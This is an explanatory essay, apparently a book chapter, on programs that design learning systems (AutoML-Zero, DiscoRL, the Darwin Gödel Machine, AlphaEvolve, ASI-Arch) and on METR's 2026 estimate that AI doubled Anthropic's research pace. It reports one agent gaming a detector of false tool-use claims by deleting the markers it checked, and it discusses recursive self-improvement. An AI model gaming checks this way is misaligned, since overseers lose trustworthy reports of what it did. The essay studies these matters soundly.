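Later experiments were less favourable to such methods. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar compared random search with DARTS, a leading method of the time, which adjusts an architecture by gradient descent. They used DARTS's own search space, or set of possible architectures, so their result does not directly contradict Zoph and Le's. In one version of random search, many random networks began training and only the best quarter went on to each longer stage. In the other, all the candidates shared one set of weights,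 so testing each one took very little computation. The table gives the error on CIFAR-10 and the perplexity on the Penn Treebank, which is roughly the number of words over which a model spreads its prediction. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as Li and Talwalkar reran it | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search, stopping weak candidates early | 56.4 | 3.03% |
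| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

When Li and Talwalkar repeated the last method with different random numbers, the perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5. Luck therefore mattered about as much as the choice of method, and the table doesn't show that random search is better than DARTS. Earlier papers had made random search look worse by testing very few random networks, in one case only one. Li and Talwalkar tested over 300 on the text and over 700 on the pictures, using about as much computing as DARTS.

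Random search still involves selection, because it tests many networks and keeps the best. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, removed that step by comparing the networks found by each of eight search methods with the average of eight random networks from the same search space. On CIFAR-10, the searched networks were between 0.48% worse and 0.74% better in relative terms. Results varied more on four other image datasets, where several methods still did worse than the random average.

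The three researchers then trained 214 random networks from the DARTS search space, and all of them reached between 96.2% and 97.6% accuracy. Even a deliberately poor set of operations lowered the average by only 0.18 percentage points. The training techniques that people had devised, such as hiding part of each picture, changed accuracy by more than three percentage points.

People had evidently designed a search space in which almost any network works well. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018) call the design of a new search space their key contribution in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, so the pioneers of the method seem to have understood how much it mattered. This is good evidence that earlier reports gave the search methods too much credit. It does not show that automated design is useless, because a narrow search space leaves little for any method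 to find.

### Starting from basic mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) set a harder test in *AutoML-Zero* by taking away the ready-made layers. They gave their program only 65 basic operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two numbers, and left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. Each candidate consists of three short functions, which all start out empty. Setup prepares the memory, Predict gives an answer for an example, and Learn changes the memory after receiving the right answer.

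The search imitates evolution. It picks a few candidates at random, copies the best of them, and makes a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction or altering a number. The changed copy then replaces the oldest candidate in the population. Each processor core could test thousands of candidates a second.

Good candidates are very rare in such a space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million matched a standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random search, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. On tasks that needed a network with two layers, random search found nothing, while evolution found both the network and backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects the error. The search procedure therefore clearly contributed to the results here, unlike in the DARTS search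 space.

Real and colleagues made backpropagation easier to rediscover in that experiment by allowing only the operations that a network trained with it needs and by fixing the length of each function to match the known solution, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. It was also only P-creative, meaning new to the system but not to history, because backpropagation was already decades old.

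They then removed these restrictions and had the program learn to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a simple two-layer network designed by people on pairs of classes not used in the search. On the original, larger pictures, the best evolved program was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the human design, with the same total amount of computing for each. The search had produced several techniques that researchers already used, including adding noise to the input and combining the weights from every stage of training.

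The search program also adapted its methods to the task. When Real and colleagues gave it only 80 training examples, a form of added noise that helps with scarce data evolved in 8 of 30 runs, but it never evolved with 800 examples. A rule that makes the steps smaller as training goes on evolved in all 30 runs when training was short, compared with 3 of 30 when it was long. Nobody had told the program which technique suits which problem, and it had no human text to copy from. This is strong evidence that a search can originate a method, even if people had the idea first.

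The human design was a weak baseline, however. The search space could not express convolution, the sliding of filters across a picture, which the best image networks relied on. People also had to repair some evolved programs by hand. For example, a program might use the square of some quantity as its step size because that value happened to suit the training tasks, and someone had to notice this and substitute an adjustable number.

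### A learning rule that beat the human ones

After AutoML-Zero, which competed with a simple network, DiscoRL competed with the best learning rules that people had written for reinforcement learning. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), examined whether a program could find alternatives to basic ideas such as the value function, which estimates how good a position is (the table in the noughts-and-crosses program is one example). Researchers at Google DeepMind published the much larger DiscoRL experiment in Nature in 2025, in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues).

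In most reinforcement learning, people decide what the system should predict and how to correct it. In DiscoRL, each agent (a program that plays a game) also outputs numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a stretch of play and the rewards that followed, and sets targets for the agent's moves and for these numbers. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets. Many agents do this at once in many games, and the training program changes the meta-network so that agents that follow its targets earn more reward. The finished meta-network is the learning rule, which researchers can use to train a new agent from scratch.

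Oh and colleagues found that the unassigned numbers had come to predict useful things, such as large rewards coming fairly soon and how undecided the agent would be about its later moves. Disco57, the rule produced by training on 57 Atari video games, scored 13.86 on those games, according to *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the article. That score was higher than any earlier rule's. It is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human player scores 1.

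The discovery process had used the same Atari games and could have fitted the rule to them, so the results on games it had not used are more important. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three sets of tasks quite different from Atari games. Disco103, a later version trained on a wider range of games, was stronger still. These results contradict the claim that programs cannot find a better learning rule than people have, at least for games with a score.

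People still wrote the rule that trained the meta-network. Turing had expected something similar when he said that learning changes only a machine's lesser rules. A program could try to discover the meta-network's training rule too, but that program would need a rule of its own.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way around this regress, a machine that can rewrite every part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting. He called it the Gödel machine. Its designer supplies a utility function, which says how much each outcome is worth, and a set of axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its environment and its code. One part of the program works on whatever task the machine has, while another searches for proofs about possible rewrites. The machine switches to new code only once it has proved that

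expected utility if it switches now > expected utility if it keeps searching

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so the comparison already accounts for the risk of settling too early for a small improvement. The proof also covers changes to the proof search itself. If the axioms are true, the machine therefore never makes a change whose expected result is worse than that of not making it.

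Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves a modern AI system, because proofs that a change will help are out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a program that uses a language model to write code. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as adding a tool for running tests, may not help, because a tool that suits one model may confuse another. The effect depends on how a model with billions of weights uses the tool in a particular task, and no practical set of axioms describes that. In principle, some useful changes may also have no proof, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

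### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The first agent was deliberately simple and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks an agent from its archive of earlier versions.
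2. The agent examines records of how it did on coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of being the next parent rises roughly with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. If the chance were exactly proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children, an agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has four children would get a weight of 0.08, while one that solves 30% and has none would get 0.30. The system is therefore quite likely to return to a weaker agent without children, which can help because some changes lead to improvements only several generations later.

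After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs in open-source Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long texts, and a peer-review step for their attempted solutions.

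Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, show where the gains came from. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, and it stayed the same while the agents it modified improved. The second removed the archive, so the system always modified the latest version. The full system did better than both. The first result matters more for recursive self-improvement because it suggests that agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents.

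Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the modifications. The software around the model improved, but the model's weights did not change. A sceptic could therefore accept the result and still say that the neural network had not improved itself. Zhang and colleagues say that such a system could in principle also train a new language model, but they left this for later because of the cost. They also wrote the procedure for choosing parents, which the agents could not change.

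Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI audited 138 problems from the version of the test that Zhang and colleagues used, and found that at least 59% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. These faults make the score a poor measure of absolute ability, but they don't easily explain the rise in the score, because the same model took the same tests throughout. The agents could have adapted to quirks of the test, although the improvements also carried over to other models and other programming tasks.

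The agents could also satisfy a test without doing what it was meant to measure. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that took part in the project, described one case when it announced the system in 2025. The researchers wanted an agent to stop falsely claiming that it had run tools, so they wrote a program that detected such claims from markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. People noticed this by reading the records, which suggests that they were still part of the verification even though the loop ran by itself.

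### Its successors

An agent with a high score does not necessarily have high-scoring descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 45% and its two descendants 44% and 43%, while another scores 40% and its descendants 48% and 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would give the first agent more weight for its score, but the newer Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second because its clade averages 46%, compared with 44% for the first. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea of valuing a change for everything that follows from it.

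Other systems vary parts of the design that Zhang and colleagues kept fixed. In Hyperagents, a 2026 system, the agents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that this brought gains in several fields, not only coding. This is an advance because the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the assumption that better coding makes an agent better at improving itself, which makes sense only when the task is coding. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents learn from one another's experience, not only from that of their own ancestors. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, without a separate period of evolution.

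These systems mostly change the programs around a language model, so they share the Darwin Gödel Machine's main limitation. A better program can improve the results a model produces, but the model's own ability should eventually limit these gains.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Two systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, use a language model to make the changes that AutoML-Zero made at random. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described FunSearch in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023), and Novikov and colleagues described its successor in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Both systems work in much the same way:

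1. A person writes a starting program, marks the part that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. The system takes a few high-scoring versions from its store and puts them into a prompt.
3. The language model writes a new version that it predicts will do better.
4. The evaluator runs the new version. If it fails or breaks the rules, the system throws it away.
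5. Otherwise the version goes into the store with its score, and may appear in later prompts.

FunSearch divides its store of programs into several separate populations so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach. It periodically empties the weakest populations and restarts them with good programs from the others.

FunSearch changes a single short function and may need millions of attempts. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines, can improve several scores at once, and usually needs only thousands of attempts, partly because it uses stronger models. Both systems are known for new results on open mathematical problems, but the method works for any problem whose solutions a program can score.

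The language model's weights stay fixed here too, so it learns from its successes only through the ones included in the next prompt. It is still much better than random mutation at proposing changes, because it was trained on a great deal of human code and mathematics. That training also makes it harder to tell where an idea came from than with AutoML-Zero, which was not trained on any such text. The evaluator filters out the model's bad proposals, so even if 99 of 100 are worthless, the hundredth can still improve the store.

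Google also applied AlphaEvolve to the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve ran on. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which the program must cut into tiles that fit on the chip. The best way to cut them depends on the size of the tables, and engineers had written rules for choosing it. AlphaEvolve found rules that made the multiplication 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues say this took days, where engineers would have needed months. AlphaEvolve separately improved how Google assigns jobs to its computers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

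This is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense, because a model helped to speed up the training of its successors. The gain is small, however. Since making one part of training 23% faster saved only 1% overall, that part must have taken up about a twentieth of the training time. If every generation saved another 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time, and Novikov and colleagues say that each round of improvement takes months. Faster training makes a model more capable only if the company uses the time saved for further training. The result still matters because Google measured it on its own production system, where engineers already had strong reasons to look for such savings.

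AlphaEvolve has also designed learning rules. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used it to search for ways to learn games with hidden information, such as poker. A standard approach keeps a running total of how much the player would have gained from each move it didn't make, and gradually discounts older entries. AlphaEvolve found a version that adjusts the discount according to how much the totals are fluctuating, and this version outperformed the best existing methods. Like DiscoRL's rule, it came from a search that people had set up, but it is readable code that people can study and correct.

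### ASI-Arch

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a 2025 paper by Yixiu Liu and colleagues, describes ASI-Arch, a system that uses language models to propose architectures, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. The system looked for improvements to linear attention, which relates words to each other with less computation than the mechanism most language models use. In 1,773 experiments, which took 20,000 hours of processor time, it found 106 architectures that Liu and colleagues describe as state of the art. The number of such architectures rose steadily with the amount of computing used, a relationship they call a scaling law for scientific discovery.

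The system completed a long series of experiments without a person directing each one, and several of its designs scored better than the human designs they were compared with. But there are good reasons to doubt that this was an AlphaGo moment. The models were small, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and many architectures that look promising at that size lose their advantage in larger models. The margins over the best human designs were also small, whereas AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by a large margin.

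Picking the best of so many candidates also produces apparent gains by chance. Suppose none of the 1,773 architectures were better than the starting design, and random variation in training typically shifted a score by half a point. The best would still appear about 1.7 points better. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by testing promising designs again at a larger size, but repeated runs with different random numbers would be more convincing.

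The scaling law is even weaker evidence. If a fixed share of experiments beats the starting design, the number of successes rises linearly with the number of experiments, even in a random search. Better evidence that the system was improving at research would be a rising share of successes, or successes that each built on the last. The obvious check, which Li and Talwalkar used, is to test random changes in the same search space with the same amount of computing.

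ASI-Arch also drew on a library of human research papers. Liu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas in each architecture came from. For the 106 best designs, it attributed about half of the ideas to the papers, most of the rest to the system's analysis of its own experiments, and fewer than a tenth to neither. These attributions are only a model's judgment, but they suggest that the system mainly recombined known ideas and learned something from its own results. Boden would call this combinational and exploratory creativity, a description that also fits much human research on architectures.

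### Which inputs the programs took over

In these experiments, programs designed much of the architecture and learning rule and wrote much of the code, tasks that people once considered the main work of designing a learning system. People still set the goal in every case and provided nearly all of the verifier.

| System | What the program took over | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | Part of the architecture, and where to search next | The goal, the labelled pictures that served as data and verifier, the menu of layers, the learning rules, and the final enlargement |
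| AutoML-Zero | The architecture and the learning rule | The goal, the labelled pictures, the basic operations, the evolutionary search, and repairs to the results |
| DiscoRL | The learning rule, and the training data, which came from the agents' own play | The games and their scores, the architecture, and the rule for training the meta-network |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and ways of working | The goal, the coding tests, the language model, the choice of parents, and a check for cheating |
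| Hyperagents | The agent's program and its procedure for modifying itself | The goal, the tests and the language model |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Writing and improving the candidate programs | The goal, the evaluator, the starting program, the language model, the search procedure, and the decision to use a result |
| ASI-Arch | The architecture, the experiments and their analysis, and part of the verifier | The goal, the training text, the benchmarks, the starting design and the library of papers |

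## Measurements of AI doing AI research in laboratories

In the experiments on automated design, programs took over a few well-defined parts of building a learning system, but AI companies now use language models throughout their research and engineering. Most figures on how much faster this lets them build the next model come from the companies themselves. On 5 November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from using AI.

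If that is right, AI is already contributing a good deal to its own successors, even if people still direct the work.

### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people's work. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

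*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount, internal surveys, counts of code, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed key staff in about 15 sessions. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR therefore worked largely from data that Anthropic had gathered.

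Anthropic also had the right to redact anything not already public. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the information was commercially sensitive and that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

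Readers can therefore judge METR's analysis of benchmark scores, but have to trust METR on much of the rest. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

### How much faster the models are improving

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and assumes that the model's score will be close to

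1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If D is 150 and a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50%. Models with abilities of 160, 170 and 180 should score 73%, 88% and 95%. The scores bunch together near the top even though the steps in ability are equal, and the index corrects for this.

Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the scores rise about as much in one year as they used to in two.

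METR gives several other figures, and press accounts do not always keep them apart.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

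The range in the last row comes from METR's statement that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This is a judgment about all the evidence, including evidence that readers cannot see, rather than a confidence interval, although thezvi labels it as one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate of a doubling to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

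The confidence interval lies well above 1, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about the method of analysis. Under some reasonable methods, the pace has hardly changed. The 1.4 also casts doubt on the headline figure. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for it from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

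Unreleased models account for some of the difference between METR's figure and an earlier estimate of 1.7, which Anthropic published in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, but Mowshowitz argues that they matter a good deal. Someone looking only at the public models could say that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace, but the newer models make that hard to maintain.

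Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or another language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. An earlier experiment suggests that the difference between the two kinds of work is large. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that had passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark from the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

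However, a benchmark that always overstates models' abilities by the same amount would not create a false acceleration. The overstatement must have grown since October 2025 to do that, perhaps because developers have increasingly trained their models on tasks with checkable answers. That seems possible, since such tasks are the easiest to train on. METR also mentions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison.

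### How much of the increase comes from AI

Models usually improve when companies train them with more computing power, so METR first considered whether Anthropic had increased its compute faster than before. METR says it is confident that this did not cause the current acceleration. It is much less certain about how much AI contributed, but guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps about 80%.

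METR reached this figure by judgment, drawing on interviews, surveys and evidence that Anthropic redacted. The interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but METR found them hard to interpret. A direct measurement would require something like withholding AI from a random half of the research teams for several months, which no company competing with rivals is likely to do.

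People can also speed up progress by having a good idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress across the industry, and the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance also played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. METR's 80% figure applies to October 2026, by which time it thinks AI's contribution had grown.

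If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. If the overall pace is instead 1.3 or 3 times its old level, the figure for AI alone would be about 1.2 or 2.6. So the central figures in METR's guess do not imply that AI alone has doubled the pace, although its range allows for that.

This brings METR closer to Anthropic's own position than the headlines suggest. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September it again found no sustained doubling due to AI, and Mowshowitz reports that the technical document for its Opus 5.5 model, published that month, put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more.

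METR read a private version of the August report and objected to the public wording. According to Brinsa, the private version put the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This criticism seems fair, because a firm statement that the factor is below two is more precise than such uncertain evidence can support.

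The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, from her reading of the policy and the report, that the company has already crossed it. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

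Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part. According to McCandlish, METR similarly concluded that AI working alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model. But METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### Productivity that people report

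Anthropic's staff describe a much larger effect than METR found. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers.

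Even if every answer were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals would not make the company progress 12 times as fast. For example, if AI made 60% of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would take 45% as long, a speedup of only about 2.2 times. Some of the remaining time may be spent waiting for experiments to finish, which faster programming does not shorten. People may also use AI for extra tasks they would not have thought worth doing before.

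Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how to convert gains in staff productivity into gains in overall progress. In an earlier analysis, when staff reported being about four times as productive, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research rejects this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that making the staff's work about five times as fast would be enough. The same survey answer could therefore mean a doubling of progress or far less, depending on which conversion is right.

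People also misjudge their own speed. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes an experiment that METR ran in the spring of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. The programmers thought that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is probably weak evidence about current tools. The gap between the programmers' estimates and their measured speed is still a reason to distrust surveys.

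METR has since used surveys itself. In one published in May (METR 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, perhaps because they had the programming experiment in mind. That month METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

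### Counting code

Counts of code avoid the problem of self-report. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its working software, and that the company's engineers each produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. But a company can merge more code without doing more research.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise still implies a large gain in researchers' productivity. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, he applies standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Under all of these models, coding agents alone appear to have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

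A common type of economic model shows what the conclusion depends on. If s is the importance of code relative to everything else a researcher does, and the amount of other work stays the same, then

gain in research output = (gain in code)^s

Eight times as much code doubles the output if s is one third, but raises it by only about 50% if s is one fifth. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real gain in code is fourfold, and with s at one third the output rises by about 60%. The result therefore depends heavily on Kwa's assumption about the quality of the code, which only Anthropic can test.

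### Measuring the share of research that AI does

The companies have also tried to measure how much of the research itself AI can do.

| Company's claim | What it means | Who rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code (Anthropic) | Claude wrote the code that the company accepted | Anthropic |
| Claude "leads" 26% of model research and development (Anthropic) | Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision | Anthropic, using its own models |
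| An "automated research intern" (OpenAI) | A system does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI |

Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads is more informative than its count of code, because it covers whole tasks. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, Claude can score as leading a task that somebody else chose and described, while a person who leads a project usually has a say in what the project is. The ratings also come from Anthropic's own models, which might share the mistakes of the models whose work they rate. The increase is probably too large to be all error, but having outside researchers rate a sample would help.

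In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an AI research intern. "Intern" is a fair name, because people at OpenAI still choose what to work on, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

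None of these measures covers the choice of research questions. RAND, an American research institute, found in October 2026 that no publicly disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda. An undisclosed system might, but companies that publicise their progress towards automated research would have little reason to hide one. So people still supply the goal, one of the six human inputs, even where AI writes most of the code.

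### Agents on whole research projects

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on complete research projects. They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

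Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The judges had written the original papers, so they knew the problem better than anyone else, but they were not neutral, since they had spent months deciding how to answer the question and might be hard on a different approach. The experiment is most useful for separating engineering, which the agents managed, from producing a result that experts accept.

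In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a different kind of project, its automated alignment researchers, which are agents that work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Their goals were measurable and fixed in advance, so the task is much more like AlphaEvolve's, where a program scores every attempt.

The agents in Kirgis's experiment had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer the question and whether the results supported a conclusion. Until the human authors read the work, the agents had no reliable verifier, such as a score, to show that they were answering a slightly different question or that a referee would find the evidence thin. Self-training on ordinary mathematics and science questions had a similar weakness.

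Automated alignment research also involved a good deal of human research before the agents started, because someone had to turn a vague concern about AI behaviour into a number worth raising. If the number measures the concern poorly, agents that search hard may find ways to raise it without addressing the concern, as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did. Choosing the measure may therefore be the hardest part to hand over to AI, and benchmark scores like those in METR's index provide little evidence about whether AI can do it.

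### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models should speed it up further. Whether this leads to runaway growth depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next round.

Call the first gain 1, and let each gain produce a further gain of r times its own size in the next round. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − r) times the first gain as the rounds continue. That is twice the first gain if r is 0.5 and five times if r is 0.8. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. A finite total may still be large. If the first gain is one doubling in training efficiency, five times that gain is five doublings, or a 32-fold improvement.

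In practice, companies also keep making progress for other reasons, such as buying more chips and hiring more people. If these add 1 unit of progress in every round, and the feedback adds r times the previous round's progress, the pace develops as follows:

| Round | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.3 |
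| 5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| Limit | 2 | 5 | None | None |

Every column includes a doubled pace. The pace levels off at double when r is 0.5, but when r is 1 or more, it passes through double in the second round and keeps accelerating. METR's estimate of about twice the old pace is therefore compatible with either a loop that fades or one that runs away, and one year of data with such wide margins is not enough to distinguish them.

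The value of r depends on how much a better model speeds up research and how much further improvement the faster research brings. The speedup should grow as AI takes over more tasks, but the improvement it brings tends to shrink as researchers use up the easy gains or when they have to wait for experiments on a limited number of chips. AlphaEvolve's small saving in Gemini's training time, for example, could not sustain a loop by itself. Because both factors change over time, r could be below 1 today and above 1 later, or the reverse.

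Economists have begun to model whether the feedback from AI doing AI research could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. METR's *Notes* describe work on this question by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how quickly software had improved as people put more research into it, and concluded that the feedback could plausibly outweigh diminishing returns. Such estimates rely on past human research, and it is uncertain how well they apply to many AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips.

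METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it says that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Mowshowitz goes further and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that the current trend will continue, which is what the disagreement over r is about.

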